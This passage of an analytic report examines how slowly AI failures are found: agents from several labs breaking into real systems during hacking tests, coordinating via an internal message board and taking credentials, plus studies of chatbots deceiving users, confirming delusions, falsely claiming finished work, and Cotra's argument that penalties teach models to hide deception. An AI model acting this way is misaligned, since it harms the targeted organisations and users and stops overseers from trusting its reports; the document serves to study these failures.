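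OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered what users had liked about it. If the 0.1% refers to all of ChatGPT's users, it amounts to hundreds of thousands of people. The company did not give safety as the reason. It had also introduced a system that estimates whether a user is under 18.

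OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products after it left ChatGPT. More importantly, OpenAI said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, and by then the company had promised to test for sycophancy. But whether those models were sycophantic depends on how they behaved in long private conversations, which few outsiders could see.

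## Agent failures found weeks or months later

A private conversation with a chatbot has at least one human reader, but an agent's work may have none. An agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it open web pages, run commands, write files or log in to other systems. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next command. The software normally keeps a transcript of every step, but the person who set the task may read only the answer. In training, software scores the answers, so there may be no person reading even those.

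In 2026, agents from several developers entered other organisations' computer systems. Four of these cases have fairly detailed public timelines. The victim caught the agents within days in one case, but nobody noticed for weeks or months in the other three.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face caught the attack itself and ended it two days after detecting it. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. The company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies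 say*.

OpenAI did not know about its role in the breach either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the breach. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the breach, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

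OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents, but the behaviour behind it had begun earlier. On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal service asking other agents for a file it could not reach, and other agents soon left notes too. Around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the service crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline on 5 July and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were accessing the internet again a day later.

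OpenAI's staff saw parts of the failure three times before the attack. The technical report acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages, and that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The detection lag was 69 days, counting from the first note. The repair in early July removed a symptom but not the cause, since the agents kept looking for ways to cheat.

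Outsiders have not checked this part of the history. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's account also changed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists later corrections to the reported length of the attack, the description of the affected data and the part played by third parties.

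### Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had entered the systems of one of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

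These runs were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, supplied the exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

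Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Nearly all of the delay in detection was therefore time in which nobody was looking.

Occasional spot checks would probably not have shortened the lag much. If staff had read a random 1% of the runs, they would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing at least one of the six. Reading 10% would have raised that chance to 47%, but it would have meant reading about 14,000 transcripts. Anthropic was quick in July because it knew what to look for after the incident at Hugging Face.

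Anyone who had opened the right transcripts could have understood them. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published it. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

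One trace of these failures did trigger an outside defence. The public registry that received the malicious software automatically removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. This dealt with the software, but Anthropic still had to tell the registry's operators where it had come from.

Google's case came from the same series of tests. In May its Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies, and Irregular informed Google at the end of July. Google notified the companies and the US authorities but did not tell the public until the Wall Street Journal asked in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google argued that it did not need to disclose the incidents because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google also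 said in a statement on 18 September that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

Irregular has confirmed that breaches disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all arose from one issue in its tests, The Business Times reports in *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The OpenAI incidents in this group are separate from the attack on Hugging Face. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) concludes that this is a story about managing a supplier, because it involves one badly configured test, and that it would be a story about what models can do if four companies had lost control of four models. She dates the incidents to May, whereas Anthropic dates its earliest to April.

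Constantin is right that these cases are not independent, and together they should count for little more than one case when we revise the odds. She also argues that a model which attacks systems in what it believes is an exercise is following the exercise's instructions. That describes most of the runs fairly well, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. A supplier's mistake also doesn't explain why several well-funded companies all failed to notice it for so long.

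### The Medicare portal

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website with figures on Australian health spending. In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer and gained access to non-public parts of the service. According to OpenAI's account, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. The company found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

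The incident happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, as shown by emails and messages the Australian government released in November. But OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public.

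Staff at Services Australia saw the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a weakness, rated the incident's impact "low" and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the incident four days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, and OpenAI apologised the following week, according to *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026).

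Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts the days from the first access to OpenAI's email. The detection lag depends on who had to make the correction. OpenAI could change its agents, and it knew within 55 days what they had done. Only Services Australia could repair its portal, and its staff first read about the weakness after 85 days. For the last 34 days before the portal went offline, OpenAI had a record of a weakness that other intruders might also have found.

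OpenAI's first description was also incomplete. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it said the model had retrieved some. A company can learn that a failure occurred weeks before it learns what the failure involved, even when it holds the transcript.

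Another Australian case took even longer to discover. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), a blog post relaying reporting by the Guardian, says that OpenAI's agents accessed historical, non-public bushfire data through a New South Wales government website in June, and that this was discovered on 29 September. OpenAI disclosed it on 2 October. By mid-August, OpenAI's review had identified other Australian incidents from June, so this one went undetected for at least six more weeks.

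### The dates side by side

The table separates discovery from disclosure. Where a source gives only a month, the detection lag is a range. The attack on Hugging Face has two rows because Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Discoverer | Public disclosure | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as a break-in | 11 July | Exact day unknown; 16 July at the latest | Hugging Face | 16 July | 5 days at most |
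| Hugging Face, as the work of OpenAI's agents | 11 July; first message between agents on 12 May | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | 21 July | 9 days; 69 from the first message |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI | 24 September, by the prime minister | 55 days at most |
| New South Wales bushfire data | June, day unknown | 29 September | OpenAI | 2 October | 91 to 120 days |
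| Anthropic's earliest incident | April, day unknown | 24 July | Anthropic | 30 July | 85 to 114 days |
| Google's Gemini incidents | May, days unknown | Late July, day unknown | Irregular informed Google | 18 September | About 7 to 13 weeks |

Most of these discoveries followed from one attack that Hugging Face caught. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and searched its older records, and its announcement prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic then told Irregular, which informed other developers within days. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been a little less conspicuous, the Medicare breach and the incidents from April and May might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

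The gap between discovery and disclosure also varied, from one day for OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack to about seven weeks for Google. When a chatbot insults people, users publish the evidence, so the developer can't decide whether the failure becomes public. The public record of agent failures can also omit those that a developer has found but considers too minor to announce, as it omitted Google's until a newspaper asked about them.

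### Why agents' failures are harder to notice

A person who reads a chatbot's threat against them can report it. When an agent enters a computer system, the owners receive network traffic that may look much like their usual traffic. The developer has the transcript, but no complaint to prompt staff to read it. In the Hugging Face case, each company held half of the evidence, and they had to compare credentials to see that the halves matched.

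The final answer may not reveal the failure either. If the model in the Medicare case had returned the correct figure for spending on skin medicines, a rater who saw only that figure would have had good reason to score it well. The score is a proxy that doesn't account for how the agent got its answer.

Many of an agent's wrong actions are wrong only because nobody authorised them. Opening a file or logging in looks ordinary unless the reader knows who was allowed to do what. Sometimes even the people involved aren't sure. OpenAI's agents retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics from a system belonging to the Victorian Department of Health, and OpenAI said it was unclear how far that information should have been accessible. By contrast, a reader can easily tell that Bing Chat shouldn't have compared a reporter to Hitler.

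OpenAI's review covers 50 petabytes of records, which would take a person 66 million years to read without a break, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. The company uses AI to go through them and spends more than $500,000 a day on the work. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations. TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* adds that a notification does not necessarily mean an agent broke into anything.

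### Test runs and released products

All four cases arose in training or testing rather than in work for customers, although some of the same models were also available as products. This weakens the comparison with chatbots, because the agents differed both in acting through tools and in having no users. Some of the long delays in finding these failures may be due to the lack of users. Testing can also miss a chatbot's failures, as it did with the GPT-4o update.

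Anthropic and OpenAI had also left out safeguards that their products have, because these would have interfered with measuring what the models could do in hacking tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI repeated its hacking test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often agents break into other people's systems in ordinary use.

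In other respects, though, failures should be easier to find in tests. The developer owns the machines, keeps complete transcripts and can read them without worrying about customers' privacy. Agents working in thousands of businesses will leave records in many places, and nobody will be able to search them all at once. If developers need months to find a failure in their own laboratories, a typical business would probably need at least as long, unless the victim notices first.

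Failures in training can also change the model, which failures in a product usually don't. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI's report doesn't establish that this taught them to look for such things. But if using the board or the internet access led to higher scores, training would have strengthened the habit while nobody knew it existed. OpenAI later stopped all work with that model and the models derived from it, which suggests it did not think closing the message board was enough.

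### Found in the end, but late

Much about these cases supports the objection. People found every one of these failures and never lost the ability to stop the agents. Hugging Face, a much smaller company than OpenAI, ended an attack by several hundred agents within days. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records and published what they found, although much of it was embarrassing. Both have since tightened their monitoring and restricted agents' internet access.

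However, the fact that people found all of these failures is almost no evidence against quiet ones, because only failures that someone detects can be reported. It matters more whether the searches have finished. OpenAI's was still under way in early October, when the company was "working back through the records month by month" and expected to notify more organisations.

More significantly, none of the failures was irreversible, but quick detection was rarely the reason. In the Medicare case the lag was up to 55 days, and people still had time because the agent was looking for a statistic and did nothing more after its run ended. An agent that used the same access to delete records would have needed only minutes. The outcome is better evidence of what these agents were trying to do than of how well anyone was watching them.

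The lags don't confirm the quiet failure stories either. Once someone read the transcripts, there was little dispute about the main facts, so these failures belong to the early legible phase. They do show that this phase can include long periods in which nobody knows what has gone wrong, which the chatbot scandals gave us little reason to expect. They also show people relying on AI to search more records than any human team could read. This is an early and so far harmless version of the machine auditors in Christiano's 2021 story, though for now a person can still check whatever the AI flags.

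These cases most weaken the claim in premise 3 that people will keep noticing the failures that matter. People noticed chatbot failures without effort, but they found the agent failures only after a conspicuous attack prompted deliberate and expensive searches. I think this is modest evidence that failures become harder to see as systems do more on their own.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff at once. It also ran an automatic reviewer over transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, and the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging, but both concern failures that OpenAI already understood. A better test would be how long it takes to discover failures that began after its monitoring changed.

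Such lags are easy to misread. Suppose half of all agent failures take 10 days to find and the other half take 100, so the true average is 55. Fifty days after a group of failures began, people will have found only the half that take 10 days, so the average lag of the known cases will be 10 days. Monitoring will seem to have improved even if nothing has changed. Planted failures would avoid this problem, because developers would know when each one began and how many had not yet been found.

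## Counts and samples of failures in everyday use

The agent failures of 2026 became known mostly because developers searched their own records. Nobody searches most everyday uses of AI this way, so the public usually hears of a failure only if the user noticed and reported it. Researchers have tried to look beyond the famous cases by collecting incident reports and using language models to analyze large samples of ordinary conversations. Some heavy AI users have also described what goes wrong in their own work.

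### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD take many of their entries from news reports. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that this reliance on news favours incidents that are new, upsetting or measurably harmful, such as those involving a death. A coding tool that falsely claims to have saved a file will rarely make the news. Entries can also take weeks or months to appear.

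A yearly total of entries in the OECD's monitor is closer to a count of news stories than a count of failures. For example, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is an AI-written summary of news about a study that documented nearly 700 cases. Those cases share one entry, and a single incident of a chatbot being rude might also get one.

### What people post about their own AI

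The study behind that entry was *Scheming in the wild*, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. "Scheming" here means covertly pursuing goals that differ from what the developer or user wants. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also counted behaviour that met only one part of this definition, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from X, published between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible their evidence was. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

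In the most widely shared incident, which accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, an agent deleted a user's emails. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Other incidents involved simple deception. One agent failed to start Claude Opus when its user asked it to, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Grok told a user for months that suggested edits to its online encyclopedia were going through a review queue, and even gave ticket numbers, but the queue did not exist.

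These reports show that models deceive and disobey people in ordinary use as well as in laboratory tests. The Grok case also shows that a person can take months to notice a deception aimed directly at them. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that incompetence may explain the worst of it, such as deleted databases.

The total of 698 is less certain than the fact that the behaviour occurs. About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. The researchers checked Claude's scoring against two human experts on 52 posts, and it agreed with their consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms. Even if Claude wrongly passed only one irrelevant post in 500, that would produce about 365 false reports, or two fifths of the 895.

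Merging duplicates also introduced small errors. The researchers counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, but by their own descriptions two were later reports of deletions already on the list and a third was a round-up of several companies' failures.

### Why the count rose

The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. We can write the number found as a product:

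incidents found = uses of AI × failures per use × share of failures that people notice and post

A rise in any of the three raises the count. As a rough check on the last one, Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked at all posts that had passed the first filter, most of which contained no credible incident. The number of these posts rose by a factor of 1.7. If that measures the growth in people's interest in posting about scheming, the other two account for a factor of about 2.9.

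Use of agents was growing at the same time. Several more capable models came out during those five months, along with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. If people were using agents about three times as much by March, failures per use might not have risen. The study has no figure for how much people used agents, and its authors say they cannot tell which explanation is right. The factor of 1.7 also does not fully account for changes in reporting, because people may have become more likely to attach the screenshots that a high score required.

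Like any record of known failures, the count leaves out those that nobody noticed. The researchers found no clear case of a model misrepresenting its own reasoning, and suggest such cases may be too subtle for users to spot. Employees often can't share transcripts from work, and less technical users may not recognise misbehaviour. The true number of failures is therefore almost certainly higher than the study's total.

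### Conversations that nobody reported

A developer can avoid relying on reports by checking every conversation in a sample. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this with 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of them had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and in this study they and their colleagues looked for a version of the same problem in individuals. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

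The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they measured the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations instead of staff. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as most coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

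| Type of potential | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

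Severe cases are a small share of conversations, but people use chatbots so much that the number is large. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. They found moderate or severe potential of any type in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

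Claude rarely pushed people into these situations. Users asked whether a partner was manipulating them or what to write to an ex, and Claude gave a confident verdict or a complete script. In some severe cases, users described surveillance by colleagues or intelligence agencies, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". These users took each reply as further proof and came back with a more elaborate theory.

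The researchers also found signs in about 1 conversation in 2,000 that a user had adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it, by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users continued to express the belief rather than regret. In about 1 conversation in 5,500, there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, often regret over a message that Claude had written. Sharma and colleagues treat both figures as lower bounds, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

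The rates depend on how accurately the models classified the conversations. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Moderate distortion of beliefs is about five times as common as severe distortion, so if Opus rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those misrated cases would make up about half of the severe total. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed to Opus.

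A critic could also object to the categories, because a transcript may not show whether a user has handed over a decision or only saved time. Plenty of people ask a friend to draft a difficult message and are glad they did. This objection is strongest for the mild cases and much weaker for cases where Claude tells someone that strangers are stalking them.

### Why ratings miss these failures

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for all three types of disempowerment.

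If a user suspects that her colleagues are conspiring against her and Claude agrees, she might feel understood and give a thumbs-up. To complain that Claude misled her, she would first have to doubt the belief it just strengthened. Consistent with this, users who had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it still rated their conversations better than average.

Conversations in which users had acted against their own values got worse ratings than average. But the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, so the low ratings partly reflect how they chose the cases. If a user gives a draft a thumbs-up, sends it, and regrets it a week later, the data include only the thumbs-up.

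The problem could get worse if developers train on such ratings. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected the ones rated highest by a preference model, the kind of model that scores answers during training. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies, which suggests that such training neither strongly encourages the behaviour nor reliably corrects it.

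User approval is higher in the worse conversations, and the people affected are content. This is the closest match in everyday data to Part I of Christiano's post *What failure looks like*, which Sharma and colleagues cite as a related threat. The match is limited because it involves individuals rather than whole societies, and because Anthropic could still find the problem by looking.

### Whether the problem is growing

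Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June but staying below 10%. The increase began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but continued for months, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift towards more personal conversations can't fully explain it either, because the increase also occurred within the riskiest subjects.

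Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, which seems to conflict with this trend. Both could be true if people began confiding in Claude more, or if different people began rating it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 300 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model makes none of those mistakes, the 300 complaints disappear from the sample, and the disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7% even though the number is still 50. The trend is weak evidence that Claude is getting worse in this respect, but it gives some reason to doubt that the problem has been solved in practice, even though scores on sycophancy tests have fallen.

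### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Six months after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though the groups may overlap.

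These numbers are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI counted people over a week and Anthropic counted conversations, and someone who talks to a chatbot every day has many chances to appear in a weekly count. Also, OpenAI counted people who may be in trouble, whatever ChatGPT said to them, so the 0.15% includes someone in a suicidal crisis who gets a good reply and calls a helpline.

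OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the replies it wanted from ChatGPT, and reported that an updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short. In an addendum to its GPT-5 documentation, OpenAI reported that the score on a mental health test rose from 0.273 for the August 2025 version to 0.926 for the October version, and the score on an emotional reliance test rose from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests don't represent average use.

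This supports the objection in one way, because OpenAI measured a subtle failure and then greatly reduced it, at least on its own tests. But the tests were new, and OpenAI had already released the August version, which scored very low on one of them. The improvement could also be smaller in practice if OpenAI trained and tested the October version on similar conversations.

OpenAI calls recognising some risks a "difficult, long-term challenge" because the signals can be spread across many ordinary messages. It developed what it calls safety summaries to help. In internal tests on everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The safeguard therefore does not annoy people, but the company also could not tell from everyday ratings if it stopped working.

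Both companies wrote the definitions and chose what to publish about their own products. Anthropic acknowledges that published analyses often answer the developer's questions rather than outside researchers', and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. Such access would let outsiders estimate how many failures ratings miss. They could take a random sample of conversations, have experts identify the harmful ones, and count how many had received a thumbs-down.

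### A heavy user's account of unfinished work

Classifiers that read personal conversations do not help much with technical work, where a failure may look like a good result. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes such failures from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He says the models often exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He says they also cheat quite often on very hard tasks, without making that clear.

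In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model presented the leftover old code as a deliberate choice to preserve compatibility. Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new computers, saw it fail and reported that the job was done. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the computers.

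When he asked a model directly whether it had done everything, the immediate answer was usually no. These failures are still in the early legible phase, because a suspicious user can expose many of them with one question. But the user has to think to ask it, and someone who runs many agents for hours at a time relies on other AI models for this check.

Greenblatt found those AI reviewers helpful but easy to mislead. They believed the first model's confident write-up and occasionally missed the kind of cheating he had told them to look for. Dishonest attempts also tended to look better than honest ones, so a good review might not reflect real progress. He says Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task.

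He thinks AI is getting better at making its work look good faster than it is getting better at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. In terms of the scores discussed earlier, the error *e* is growing faster than the real worth *v*. His evidence for this trend is mostly his own impression. He also thinks stronger forms of this tendency could lead to a takeover like the one in Christiano's 2021 story.

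He sees no sign of a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. He guesses that training rewarded models for appearing to succeed on tasks that were hard to grade, and that this behavior carried over into real work. In some of his examples, he isn't sure whether the model was misbehaving or not capable enough.

### Anthropic's more favourable picture

Anthropic's published reports on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave Greenblatt the impression that the models were very well behaved. Anthropic called their successor, Claude Mythos Preview, "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". Greenblatt had not used Mythos Preview, but he guessed from the published evidence that it was somewhat better behaved than the earlier models, though its worst actions might be more serious because it was more capable.

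The two descriptions probably differ partly because they cover different kinds of work. Greenblatt gives models unusually hard tasks that are difficult to check, and often lets the models run unsupervised. He expects far fewer problems for someone who works closely with a model on ordinary programming. If Anthropic's tests are closer to ordinary programming than to his projects, both descriptions could be accurate.

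He also suspects that Anthropic has tuned its models to its own measures, and that commercial incentives may influence what it writes. Fixed tests can also mislead because misbehaviour is most common near the limit of what a model can do. A better model may pass all the old tests and misbehave just as often on the harder work people now give it. One figure in Anthropic's own report partly supports his doubts. When testers gave Mythos Preview impossible tasks and clearly told it not to cheat, it still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models.

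His account also has weaknesses. It comes mainly from one person, with some impressions from colleagues, and it has no comparison group. For example, he saw more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he had started giving models harder tasks at about the time Opus 4.6 came out. An expert who takes the time to check finished work can find a kind of failure that neither complaints nor Anthropic's tests would pick up, but such a report can't show how common that failure is among other users.

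### What he expects to change

Greenblatt thinks companies will fix much of this, since unreliable work makes their products less useful. He gives about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI for work like his. He gives about a 45% chance that it will nearly disappear. Both forecasts refer to tasks that are as hard for future models as his are for current ones.

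But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and judging an answer may take almost as much effort as producing one. Much AI safety research is like this, so he worries that developers will rely on AI for safety work before it can do that work honestly.

If both of his forecasts are right, premises 2 and 3 of the objection will hold for most commercial work and fail for some of the work that matters most. Users will be able to judge the first forecast by April 2027 from their own experience. The second is much harder to test, because a shortage of complaints would be weak evidence. Someone would have to pay specialists to spend days or weeks examining a random sample of work that models had reported as finished.

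## Experiments on what correction leaves behind

Greenblatt expects companies to train most of this cheating out of their models. But when a developer penalises a failure that people have noticed, the model may lose the tendency behind it, or keep it and show it only where people are less likely to notice. Researchers can rarely tell which has happened from records of everyday use. They can learn more from experiments, because they know what they trained into the model and can look for it afterwards in situations the correction did not cover.

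### Cotra's argument about penalties

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra explains why a penalty might only hide a failure. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains an AI, Alex, on human feedback across a very wide range of tasks. Alex can plan far ahead and understands that people are training it. Because its raters make systematic mistakes, Alex scores best by appearing honest and deceiving them when that raises its score. Cotra calls this playing the training game.

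Suppose Magma discovers one of Alex's lies and replaces the good score with a very bad one. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra argues that Alex would probably learn to avoid only the lies that people might find out about and rescore later.

Suppose a deception gains *g* points if nobody discovers it and loses *L* points if somebody does, and the probability of discovery is *q*. A system that maximizes its expected score will deceive when (1 − *q*) × *g* is greater than *q* × *L*, or equivalently when *q* is less than *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*). If *g* is 1 and *L* is 4, it deceives whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Raising the penalty to 99 lowers that threshold to 1%. The heavier penalty prevents many more deceptions, but those that remain are the ones people are least likely to discover.

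Magma could also set traps, such as an apparent chance for Alex to edit its own scores, and penalise Alex for falling for them. Cotra agrees that this would prevent some bad behaviour, including some that Alex could have got away with, because Alex would sometimes mistake a real opportunity for a trap. But if Alex finds a security hole using knowledge that no human has, it can be fairly sure that the hole is not a trap.

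The calculation assumes that training changes only what Alex expects to happen, not what it wants. Cotra considers three reasons to doubt this. Telling the truth may be simpler than maintaining a lie. Alex may learn to dislike trickery early on, while it is still easy to catch, just as children learn not to steal and mostly still don't as adults. And training has often produced better results than theorists expected.

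She finds none of these convincing. She thinks deception would raise the score by too much for a small advantage in simplicity to matter, and that a model that has already read about machine learning is not much like a child. She agrees that training has worked surprisingly well, but at producing models that score highly, which is what worries her. Her replies are strongest where raters have large blind spots, but a mild preference for honesty might be enough to keep a model honest where an honest answer scores almost as well as a deceptive one.

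Like Karnofsky, Cotra doubted that experiments on 2022 models could settle the question, because those models were too weak to play the training game. Many of the experiments below used small models, so her caution still applies to both reassuring and alarming results from them.

### When raters cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human ratings makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

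The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the text. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers tried two scoring models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies.

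| Task | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific scoring model | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, general scoring model | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

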